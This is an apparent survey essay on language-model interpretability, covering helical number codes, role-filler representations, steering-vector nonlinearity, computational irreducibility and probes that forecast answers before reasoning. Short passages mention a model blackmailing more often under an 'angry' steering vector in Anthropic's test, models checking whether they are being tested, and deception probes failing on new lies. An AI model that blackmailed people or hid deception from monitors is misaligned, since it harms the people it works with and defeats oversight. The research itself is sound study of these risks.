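Numbers don't repeat as days do, but their last digits do. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a generalised helix. A helix combines a straight line with circles, so the representation of a number a includes

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

with a cosine and sine for each of several periods T. If T is 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36°, and numbers with the same last digit are at the same angle.

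The models add numbers with what Kantamneni and Tegmark call the Clock algorithm, which adds angles. With T = 10, the number 8 is at 288° and 5 is at 180°. The sum is 468°, the same angle as 108°, which stands for a last digit of 3. On a circle with T = 100, the angles are 28.8° and 18°, and their sum, 46.8°, stands for 13. In terms of coordinates, the calculation for angles x and y is

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

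sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

These formulas multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, which a linear function of the two can't do. So the model must use non-linear steps, even though linear probes could read every coordinate those steps use.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models add numbers using circles for accuracy, much as people add with decimal digits instead of a slide rule, even though adding along a straight line seems simpler. If a line of length 2 holds the numbers from 0 to 99, neighbours are only 0.02 apart, and a little noise is enough to confuse them. On a circle with a diameter of 2 and a period of 10, neighbouring digits are 0.62 apart. Preliminary tests on GPT-J support this explanation, because its linear representation was so noisy that adding along it would have been considerably less accurate.

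A probe trained to predict a number's size would find the straight part of the helix, which is a real direction, but would miss the circles the model uses for addition. Lee and colleagues list another spiral in Llama-3-70B, for the elements of the periodic table.

### Positions stored by size

Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a representation that can't be described by a single direction or even a few dimensions. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single vector, to repeat the sequence afterwards. The networks stored each token at an order of magnitude that depended on its position.

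Decimal notation works in a similar way. A network could store the sequence 2, 1, 7 as

2 + 0.1 + 0.07 = 2.17

All three digits lie along the same line, and each digit's scale shows its position. A few thresholds are enough to read the first digit, but no single threshold can detect whether the third digit is 7, because 2.17 and 5.37 are positive cases while 2.16 and 5.36 are negative. Reading the third digit requires finding and subtracting the first, then the second, and looking at what is left. Csordás and colleagues report that these layered features can't be located in separate linear subspaces, so this representation is a counterexample even to the looser version of the strong form, which allows circles.

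This result is weaker evidence about chatbots because the networks were small and had to compress a whole sequence into one vector. A transformer keeps an activation for every token and can use earlier ones through attention, so it has less need for this kind of compression.

### Who did what to whom

Sentences also need some way to keep words and positions together. If an activation were just the sum of directions for "actor", "chef" and "see", it would be the same for "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models store sums of role-and-filler pairs, known as tensor product representations. The filler is a word, and the role is its position, such as subject or object. With a vector f for each filler and r for each role,

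h = Σ f_i ⊗ r_i

where ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "actor", (0, 1) for "chef", (1, 1) for the subject and (1, −1) for the object. Leaving out the verb, we get:

| | Actor sees chef | Chef sees actor |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's contribution | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 0) |
| Chef's contribution | (0, 0, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
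| Sum | (1, 1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, 1) |

The average of the first two numbers and the average of the last two together form the vector for the subject. This vector is (1, 0), or "actor", for the sentence in which the actor sees the chef, and (0, 1), or "chef", for the other sentence. Both averages are weighted sums, so linear probes can recover who did what. This works for any set of roles whose vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

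Zhang and McCoy tested the idea on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted role and filler vectors, followed by one linear transformation, to the vectors that six models produced for these sentences. The fitted sums explained more than 90% of the variation in the vectors from three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. For the other three, the language models Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, they used the activation at the full stop, and the sums explained more than 60% of the variation. Probes calculated from the fitted vectors performed about as well as probes trained in the usual way.

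Unlike the recurrent networks, this finding can be reconciled with the hypothesis by treating "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as two separate concepts, each with its own direction. But that would hide the fact that both concepts involve an actor, and it would require 154 unrelated directions for the 77 occupations in two positions. The role-and-filler account adds a rule for how the directions relate. So far the evidence comes from sentences with a single fixed structure, and the researchers chose the roles by hand.

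They also trained recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens. When they replaced the networks' internal vectors with fitted sums, the output was still correct 99.97% of the time. This can be consistent with the results of Csordás and colleagues, because storage by size is also a sum of role-and-filler pairs, in which the roles are the numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01. These roles are not linearly independent, so linear probes can't separate the fillers. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee that linear probes will work. Zhang and McCoy's probes were less accurate at some positions in the gated networks, which could be a sign of storage by size.

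### One vector, four behaviours

All these examples concern how a network stores information. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) examines what happens when someone adds a vector to the activations of an ordinary language model. Its experiments test Chris Olah of Anthropic's 2024 claims that the strength of a feature corresponds to the length of its vector and that a model represents a combination of features by adding their vectors.

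To test the claim about strength, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding v at each strength steered the model towards a different task, such as writing responses with a negative tone, without producing the other three behaviours. If length measured only intensity, a longer vector in the same direction should have produced a stronger version of the same behaviour.

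One test of the claim about combinations used two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task. Their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task instead of combining the first two.

It isn't hard to see how a network with non-linear steps could do this. Let x be the distance that steering moves an activation along v. Three neurons in a later layer could together compute

ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

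This is 1 when x is 2, and 0 when x is below 1 or above 3. A second group of neurons could respond only around x = 5 and push the output towards something else. For two vectors, a neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1.5) is 0 when one distance is 1 and the other is 0, but active when both are 1. These illustrations show why the network's structure does not ensure that added vectors have simple effects on later layers. Hewitt had already argued in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that they need not.

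One objection is that these vectors were optimized by gradient descent to have exactly these strange properties, so they may have nothing to do with the features the model uses when it processes ordinary text. Difference-in-means vectors and autoencoder features might behave better.

Hewitt sees no reason to call vectors made by averaging activations more natural, since an average in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object. He adds that optimised vectors steer better and damage the quality of the text less. He argues that anyone who thinks naturalness is important should define it and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples. He accepts that such a definition may exist.

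Given this objection, the experiments prove that adding vectors has no reliable linear effect in general, but they don't show how often an ordinary steering vector behaves this way. Hewitt himself says that some directions may really be linear, and that models often represent high-level concepts in a form that is easy to read. Still, at least one vector that nobody optimised to behave strangely has behaved similarly. In Anthropic's blackmail test, a moderate amount of the "angry" vector made blackmail more common, while a large amount tended to produce a different response. Testing a steering vector at one strength is therefore weak evidence of its effect at another strength or alongside a second vector.

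Steering can have side effects even when every concept has a direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in two dimensions. At most two of their directions can be perpendicular to each other. If these are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the third is (0.6, 0.8), adding the third also moves the activation 0.6 along the first and 0.8 along the second. A probe can still work with some of this interference, but steering adds it to the activation that is passed to all the later layers.

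### Making the hypothesis testable

According to Lee and colleagues, the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" appeared in two papers in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature, and the dataset used to test it.

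No result could clearly refute the claim that language models represent truth linearly, because its defenders can always point to another layer or dataset. A testable claim would be that a linear probe at layer 12 of Llama-2-13B can separate true from false statements in a particular set of sentences about cities. The definition of the feature matters as much as the location. The change from "king" to "queen" and the assumption that a nurse is a woman both involve gender, but evidence of a direction for one isn't evidence for the other. In a model trained on Othello games, whether the board looked linear depended on whether the labels were "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours".

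The drawback is that each result covers very little. Physicists can keep testing a hypothesis about the same universe, as Lee and colleagues point out, whereas new language models keep replacing the ones researchers have studied. A well-specified result for one model may not hold for the next.

While this proposal specifies where a claim applies, Yao and colleagues want researchers to specify what it means. Their "group action" is a precise way of saying which changes to a model's coordinates make no real difference. A complete claim has four parts:

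- **G**, the changes of coordinates that count as mere redescription.
- **M**, the kind of object that represents the concept, such as a steering vector, a probe or a plane.
- **F**, the procedure for finding that object.
- **P**, the property that the object supposedly has.

If we change the coordinates in a way that G allows, the procedure must find the same object in its new coordinates, and the property must still hold. For example, the steering vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If we double the first coordinate and adjust the rest of the model to match, they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are about 53° apart. The claim that they are perpendicular is therefore meaningful only if G excludes such stretching. By contrast, if a flat boundary separates two groups of activations, a flat boundary still separates them after the stretch.

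Difference-in-means gives the same vector, expressed in the new coordinates, but the first principal component may point in a different direction, because stretching an axis increases the variation along it.

G isn't entirely a matter of choice. Attention compares tokens through the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Doubling every query and halving every key leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the length of a query vector can't be a fact about what the model computes. Other changes that preserve the model's behaviour alter the angles between queries. Yao and colleagues conclude that claims about angles and lengths, which are common evidence for linear representations, need more justification at some places in a model than at others.

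The two proposals work well together. Someone who followed only the survey's rules could still use a probe's success to justify a steering vector, which is a different kind of object. The rules about coordinates would prevent that, but they would still allow someone to state a precise claim about one layer and then apply it to another.

### What a linear probe needs

A linear probe only needs a flat boundary that separates two classes of activations on the texts where people will use it. It can therefore work even if the concept curves through several dimensions, the points between its values are meaningless, and adding the probe's direction to the model's activations has unpredictable effects.

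Garg and colleagues stress that an activation can be a sum of concept directions even when a linear probe can't recover each concept's strength. For example, if three concepts share two dimensions and can all be active at once, two numbers aren't enough to determine the three strengths. A probe's failure therefore doesn't rule out linear storage, and a probe can also succeed when the representation is a circle.

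Probes could also entirely miss what Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls tacit representations. In these, a system behaves as if it had some knowledge, but no part of it stands for that knowledge. A network that plays chess probably has an explicit representation of the board, but it might have no variable for the rule for how knights move and instead follow that rule through many small calculations spread over its weights. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because something must use the explicit representations. If every rule for using them needed its own representation, using that representation would require another rule, and so on without end.

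If a network that plays a board game uses a rule that it doesn't represent as a direction, linear probes could read the position of every piece, and perhaps the network's next move, without finding the rule. Even a complete list of the network's directions would leave out part of how it plays.

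## Does the success of probes show that models are computationally reducible?

The success of probes doesn't by itself show that models are computationally reducible. A process is computationally reducible if someone can find its outcome with much less computation than running it takes. Most probes read a variable that the model has already computed, so the model still has to do nearly all of the computation. Probes that predict an answer before the model has reasoned its way to it come closer to a shortcut, but they tend to do worse on tasks where reasoning helps.

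### Processes with and without a formula

The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), explains the difference with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change colour at once, each according to a fixed rule about its own colour and those of its neighbours. Under one simple rule, Rule 250, a cell becomes black if either neighbour is black. Under Rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if it and its right neighbour are both white, and otherwise takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour. Starting from a single black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the two rules give:

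| Step | Rule 250 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10101 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 101010101 | 110010001 |
| 5 | 10101010101 | 11011110111 |

In Rule 250, the centre cell is black after an even number of steps and white after an odd number, so we can use this formula to tell that it will be black after a million steps without running the rule. In Rule 30, the centre cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, and the obvious way to find its colour after a million steps is to run all of them.

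Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict it without going through almost as many steps as the process itself, even if they know the rule and the starting state exactly. He adds that one can always construct some formula for the outcome, but he counts a process as reducible only if the formula is simple and easy to evaluate.

Wolfram expects almost every system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple to be irreducible. Irreducibility is very hard to prove, because a proof has to rule out every possible shortcut. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth cell of Rule 30's centre column takes work that grows at least in proportion to n. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, proved that the repeating patterns along Rule 30's diagonals get longer without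 limit, but this doesn't settle the centre-column question.

Even an irreducible process has parts that are easy to predict, which Wolfram calls pockets of computational reducibility. In Rule 30, no cell more than t places from the centre can be black after t steps. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but a simple law relates its temperature, pressure and volume. Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that there are infinitely many such pockets and that science mostly studies them. He also trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton to predict the second half of a pattern from the first. The network was usually right about the simple parts, but only roughly right about the complicated ones.

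### Do trained networks just happen to work?

Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) applies these ideas to neural networks. Very simple programs can produce a huge variety of complex behaviour. He argues that training searches this variety until it finds a computation that "just happens" to give the right results, rather than assembling a mechanism piece by piece. Since he expects such computations to be irreducible, he thinks we can trace their steps but shouldn't expect a general explanation of why they work. He also thinks that training would lose much of its power if it were restricted to mechanisms we can understand.

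Wolfram's evidence comes from very small models. One kind is a grid of cells, each of which follows one of two rules. Training changes the rule for one random cell at a time and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. He trained such grids to produce a pattern that dies out after exactly 50 steps, to compute small logical functions, and to reproduce a simple mathematical function. Different runs found different solutions, and most had no recognisable mechanism, even where he could design a simple one by hand. He also trained a tiny transformer-like model that could continue a sine wave but not a more complicated curve.

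These experiments show that random changes can train very simple systems and that the results can look messy, but they don't establish that the results are irreducible. Wolfram judged irreducibility mainly from how complicated the patterns looked, without proving that no shortcut existed or training probes to look for hidden variables. None of his models learned from a large body of text.

The training method also affects how orderly a solution is. When Wolfram started from a uniform grid and always made the single most helpful change, he got an orderly, mechanical way to make a pattern last a set number of steps. The same method got stuck when he tried to train a grid to compute the mathematical function. Language models learn by gradient descent, which also follows the direction of steepest improvement, so the messy results of random mutation may be a poor guide to them. Neel Nanda reverse-engineered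 a network that had learned clock-like addition by gradient descent, and its mechanism was regular enough to write down.

The results on Othello and refusal count against the strongest version of Wolfram's claim, that networks only happen to work. If that were so, we would have little reason to expect an adjustable variable for every square of an Othello board, or a direction that controls refusal. The results are compatible with a weaker version, because he allows for pockets of reducibility in trained networks and leaves open whether these will involve anything people care about.

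*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further than Wolfram by equating the valuable part of what a model does with the part nobody can explain. It cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. But an explanation that is wrong once in a thousand cases is consistent with the theorem and can still be useful.

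### The dispute over predicting AI systems

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 forum essay, uses irreducibility to argue against trying to understand advanced AI in detail. It compares such systems to ecosystems and brains, in which many parts interact with each other and with a changing environment. It argues that the most efficient way to predict what such a system will do is to run it in the same environment. Its main cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up, whose failure it attributes to irreducibility. Simplified models can still make reliable predictions, but only about a limited range of questions.

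In the comments, a reader named Erik replied that those limited questions may be the important ones. Someone who understands roughly how AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, chooses moves can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its every move without running it. Similarly, researchers might find out whether a model is checking for signs that it is being tested without predicting every word it will write.

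Others made related objections:

- Beth pointed out that the argument would also apply to people, yet we can often predict what people will do from their goals, habits and knowledge.
- Beren listed reasons why networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can read every activation exactly, change any of them, and repeat an experiment on identical copies.
- Another reader objected to treating predictability as all or nothing. Chemistry makes good predictions about new situations and ecology makes poor ones, and it's hard to tell in advance which of them the study of networks will resemble.

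Beren's point weakens the comparison with the Human Brain Project but doesn't answer the argument from irreducibility, since we can also read every cell of Rule 30 exactly. Erik's and Beth's replies are stronger. The author accepted that broad predictions are possible, but doubted that researchers would find them quickly or that predictions based on internal data would hold in an unfamiliar environment.

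Later work on probes gives both sides some support. Google and Anthropic use probes for the narrow task of detecting harmful requests, without predicting the whole reply. But many deception probes failed on new kinds of lie, as the author might have expected. Irreducibility doesn't explain most of these failures, though, because the activations often still contained the information the probes missed.

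### Reading a result after the work is done

A process can have a short description without being computationally reducible, because working out its behaviour from that description may still take a lot of computation. Wolfram points out that Rule 30 has a very short description, just its rule and starting cell, but this doesn't let us find a distant row without a lot of computation.

A probe reduces the thousands of numbers that describe a model's state at one moment to a single score, but we have to run the model to get those numbers. Similarly, we can reduce a row of Rule 30 to a single number by counting its black cells, which is a linear readout that gives every cell a weight of 1. The counts for the rows in the table are 1, 3, 3, 6, 4 and 9. This readout is simple, but we have to produce row one million before we can count its black cells.

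If a model has 32 layers that each take the same amount of compute and a probe reads layer 16, we can skip at most half of the computation for that token, even if the probe takes no compute. Google's probes add so little compute because Gemini computes the activations anyway.

For some problems, a successful probe would even be evidence that the model had done a lot of computation. Suppose we give a model a very large number n that is the product of two primes, and train a linear probe to predict the remainder when the smaller prime is divided by 3. The remainder when n is divided by 3 doesn't determine the answer. Both 35 = 5 × 7 and 77 = 7 × 11 leave a remainder of 2, but their smaller primes, 5 and 7, leave remainders of 2 and 1.

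If the probe worked on new numbers that were hard to factor, the model must have done most of the computation needed to find p, or at least its remainder, because a weighted sum is far too simple to do it. The model might not represent this remainder as a separate variable, but its activations would have to contain the result of a difficult calculation. The probe would not let us avoid that calculation.

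A decoded variable is more useful for prediction when a simple rule connects it to what the model does next. In Othello, a short program can work out the board from the moves so far and then list the legal next moves, so it can predict most of what Othello-GPT will treat as legal without running any of the model's layers. The experiments with probes and edited boards helped show that the model's behaviour follows the board. But the researchers already knew the rules of the game, and nobody has equally simple rules for ordinary conversation.

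### Forecasting an answer before the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a probe could predict the answer before the reasoning began, we could skip hundreds or thousands of tokens. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. They took the activation at the last token before the reasoning and used a difference-in-means direction to predict which of two answers the model would give.

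The table compares the probes' AUROCs with the effect of reasoning on accuracy, averaged over the five models.

| Task | Average change in accuracy with reasoning | AUROC of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | −0.2 points | 0.99–1.00 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | +1.2 points | 0.99–1.00 |
| Is this statement about sport plausible? | +9.4 points | 0.81–0.96 |
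| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | +9.7 points | 0.69–0.88 |

The forecasts were almost perfect on the two tasks where reasoning made little difference on average, and less accurate on the other two. This suggests that the models often computed their answers to the easier questions before they wrote any reasoning, but worked out more of the logic problems while writing it. The pattern isn't exact, since Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on the logic problems, 24.2 points, and also had the most accurate forecasts on them.

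A probe can accurately forecast a model's answer even if that answer could still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced correct reasoning with a version containing a mistake, every model changed its answer to more than half of the anachronism questions, even though the original forecasts on that task were nearly perfect. The probe may detect only which answer the model currently favours, much as some correctness probes may detect only which answer is most probable.

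Steering along the probe's direction changed the models' answers more often than steering along random directions did. In one case, a steered model's output supported the new answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi was a basketball player. The researchers added the vector at every token of the reasoning and answer, so the result shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the activation before the reasoning had already determined it.

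Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point in a model's reasoning where its answer settles. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and measured its confidence. They left out problems the model could solve without reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence often accounted for most of the increase. This jump came 13–23% of the way through the reasoning for a Gemma 4 model and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b.

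They then trained small attention probes to detect when the answer had settled, and stopped the reasoning there. The median saving ranged from 6% to 55% of the reasoning, depending on the model and the problems, with little loss of accuracy. Saving half the work is useful, but the formula for Rule 250 saves far more, since it replaces a million steps with one.

The answer depended much more on the reasoning before the jump than on the reasoning after it. On competition maths problems, changing 20% of the numbers before the jump left gpt-oss-20b's answer the same in only 61% of cases, compared with 95% when the changes came afterwards. Changing half of the numbers in the later text still altered the answer in 28% of cases.

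*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) provides further evidence that the early steps help produce the answer. Researchers stopped two Qwen 2.5 models after each step of their solutions to school maths problems. They concluded that the models work towards the answer step by step as they write, although a model that reads a finished solution tends to copy the answer stated in it.

Predicting whether an answer will be right may be easier than predicting the answer itself. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes on the first few tokens of reasoning could predict whether the solution would be correct, even after controlling for difficulty. Such a prediction is useful but doesn't supply the steps of the solution, just as we can predict that AlphaZero will win without predicting its moves.

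### A shortcut for averages

The clearest mathematical shortcut for a neural network gives its average output rather than its output on a single input. The usual way to estimate this average is to run the network on many random inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate it from the weights without running the network.

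A single neuron shows why this can work. Suppose its input x is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and its output is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The average output is exactly

1 / √(2π) ≈ 0.399

The formula gives the exact average at once. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006, and halving that error would take four times as many inputs.

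A whole network has no formula this simple, so Wu and colleagues approximate the distribution of activations at each layer. They start with the averages, variances and correlations of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes them. More accurate versions also track how the activations depart from a normal distribution. They proved that, for networks with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, the best version needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling when the permitted error is small enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling.

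The method reveals something about a network with less computation than running it on many inputs. It was also especially good at estimating the probability of rare outputs, which could matter for finding rare failures. But the networks had random weights and normally distributed inputs. Training creates dependencies between weights, and no simple formula describes the distribution of real conversations, so we can't assume the method would work for a chatbot.

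### Why would learned concepts be shared?

Probes work with labels that people chose, which suggests that models often learn concepts similar to ours. The natural abstractions proposal is that some concepts summarize the world well for almost anyone who learns to predict it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which two agents that make the same predictions must share a concept, in the sense that one agent's variable is a function of the other's.

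Their central idea is a variable that separate parts of the data all reveal, and that explains everything those parts have in common. Suppose someone flips a bent coin 2,000 times. Either half of the flips gives a good estimate of the coin's bias, and once we know the bias, the first half doesn't help us predict the second. Two agents that both predict the flips well should therefore have some way to represent the bias, even if they describe it differently. The theorems still hold approximately when the data only approximately meet the conditions.

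This could explain why models have variables for places, dates or board positions, but it doesn't imply that a linear probe can read them or that they are easy to compute. For example, the smaller prime factor of n is a function of n, but that doesn't make it easy to find.

Comparisons between models give mixed evidence that they share concepts. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that models converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. One test is to compare each item's nearest neighbours in two models. If the three nearest neighbours of "dog" are "wolf", "cat" and "fox" in one model and "wolf", "cat" and "horse" in the other, the overlap is 2/3.

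In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger models can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. To correct for this, they shuffled the items in one model so they no longer matched those in the other, and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After this correction, the apparent convergence on several measures of overall similarity largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were close neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

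*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two questions, because the overall measures depended on distances while the neighbour measure did not. The paper introduces an overall measure that ignores distances. This measure joins all the items in each model into the tree with the shortest total length, then counts how many links the two trees share. Agreement on these links survived the correction and generally increased with the models' capability. The agreement was much weaker when the lengths of the links also had to match.

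Models therefore seem more alike in which things they represent as related than in how far apart they place them. This gives some support to the idea of shared concepts, but a linear probe depends on where the activations lie, not just on which ones are neighbours. Bending a flat sheet of points into a bowl can keep every point's nearest neighbours the same while changing which groups a flat boundary can separate. So we can't conclude that a probe trained on one model will work on another.

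Models that behave alike can also compute in different ways. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting point. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads (the units in the attention part of each layer) that carried the answer to a simple task. Some runs needed one head, some two and others at least three, although their accuracy was similar. This fits Wolfram's observation that different runs find different solutions.

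It doesn't follow that nobody can explain those mechanisms. He and colleagues also calculated how many experiments it takes to establish a specific claim about a network. If the acceptable chance of wrongly accepting the claim is α, and each experiment provides on average D units of evidence against the nearest alternative that would make it false, the minimum is about

ln(1/α) / D

With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, this is about 300 experiments. In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they tested 223 claims about which heads carry an answer and established 220 of them, usually with about as many experiments as they had predicted. The claims were about short tasks, and explaining how a model works through a long problem would be much harder.
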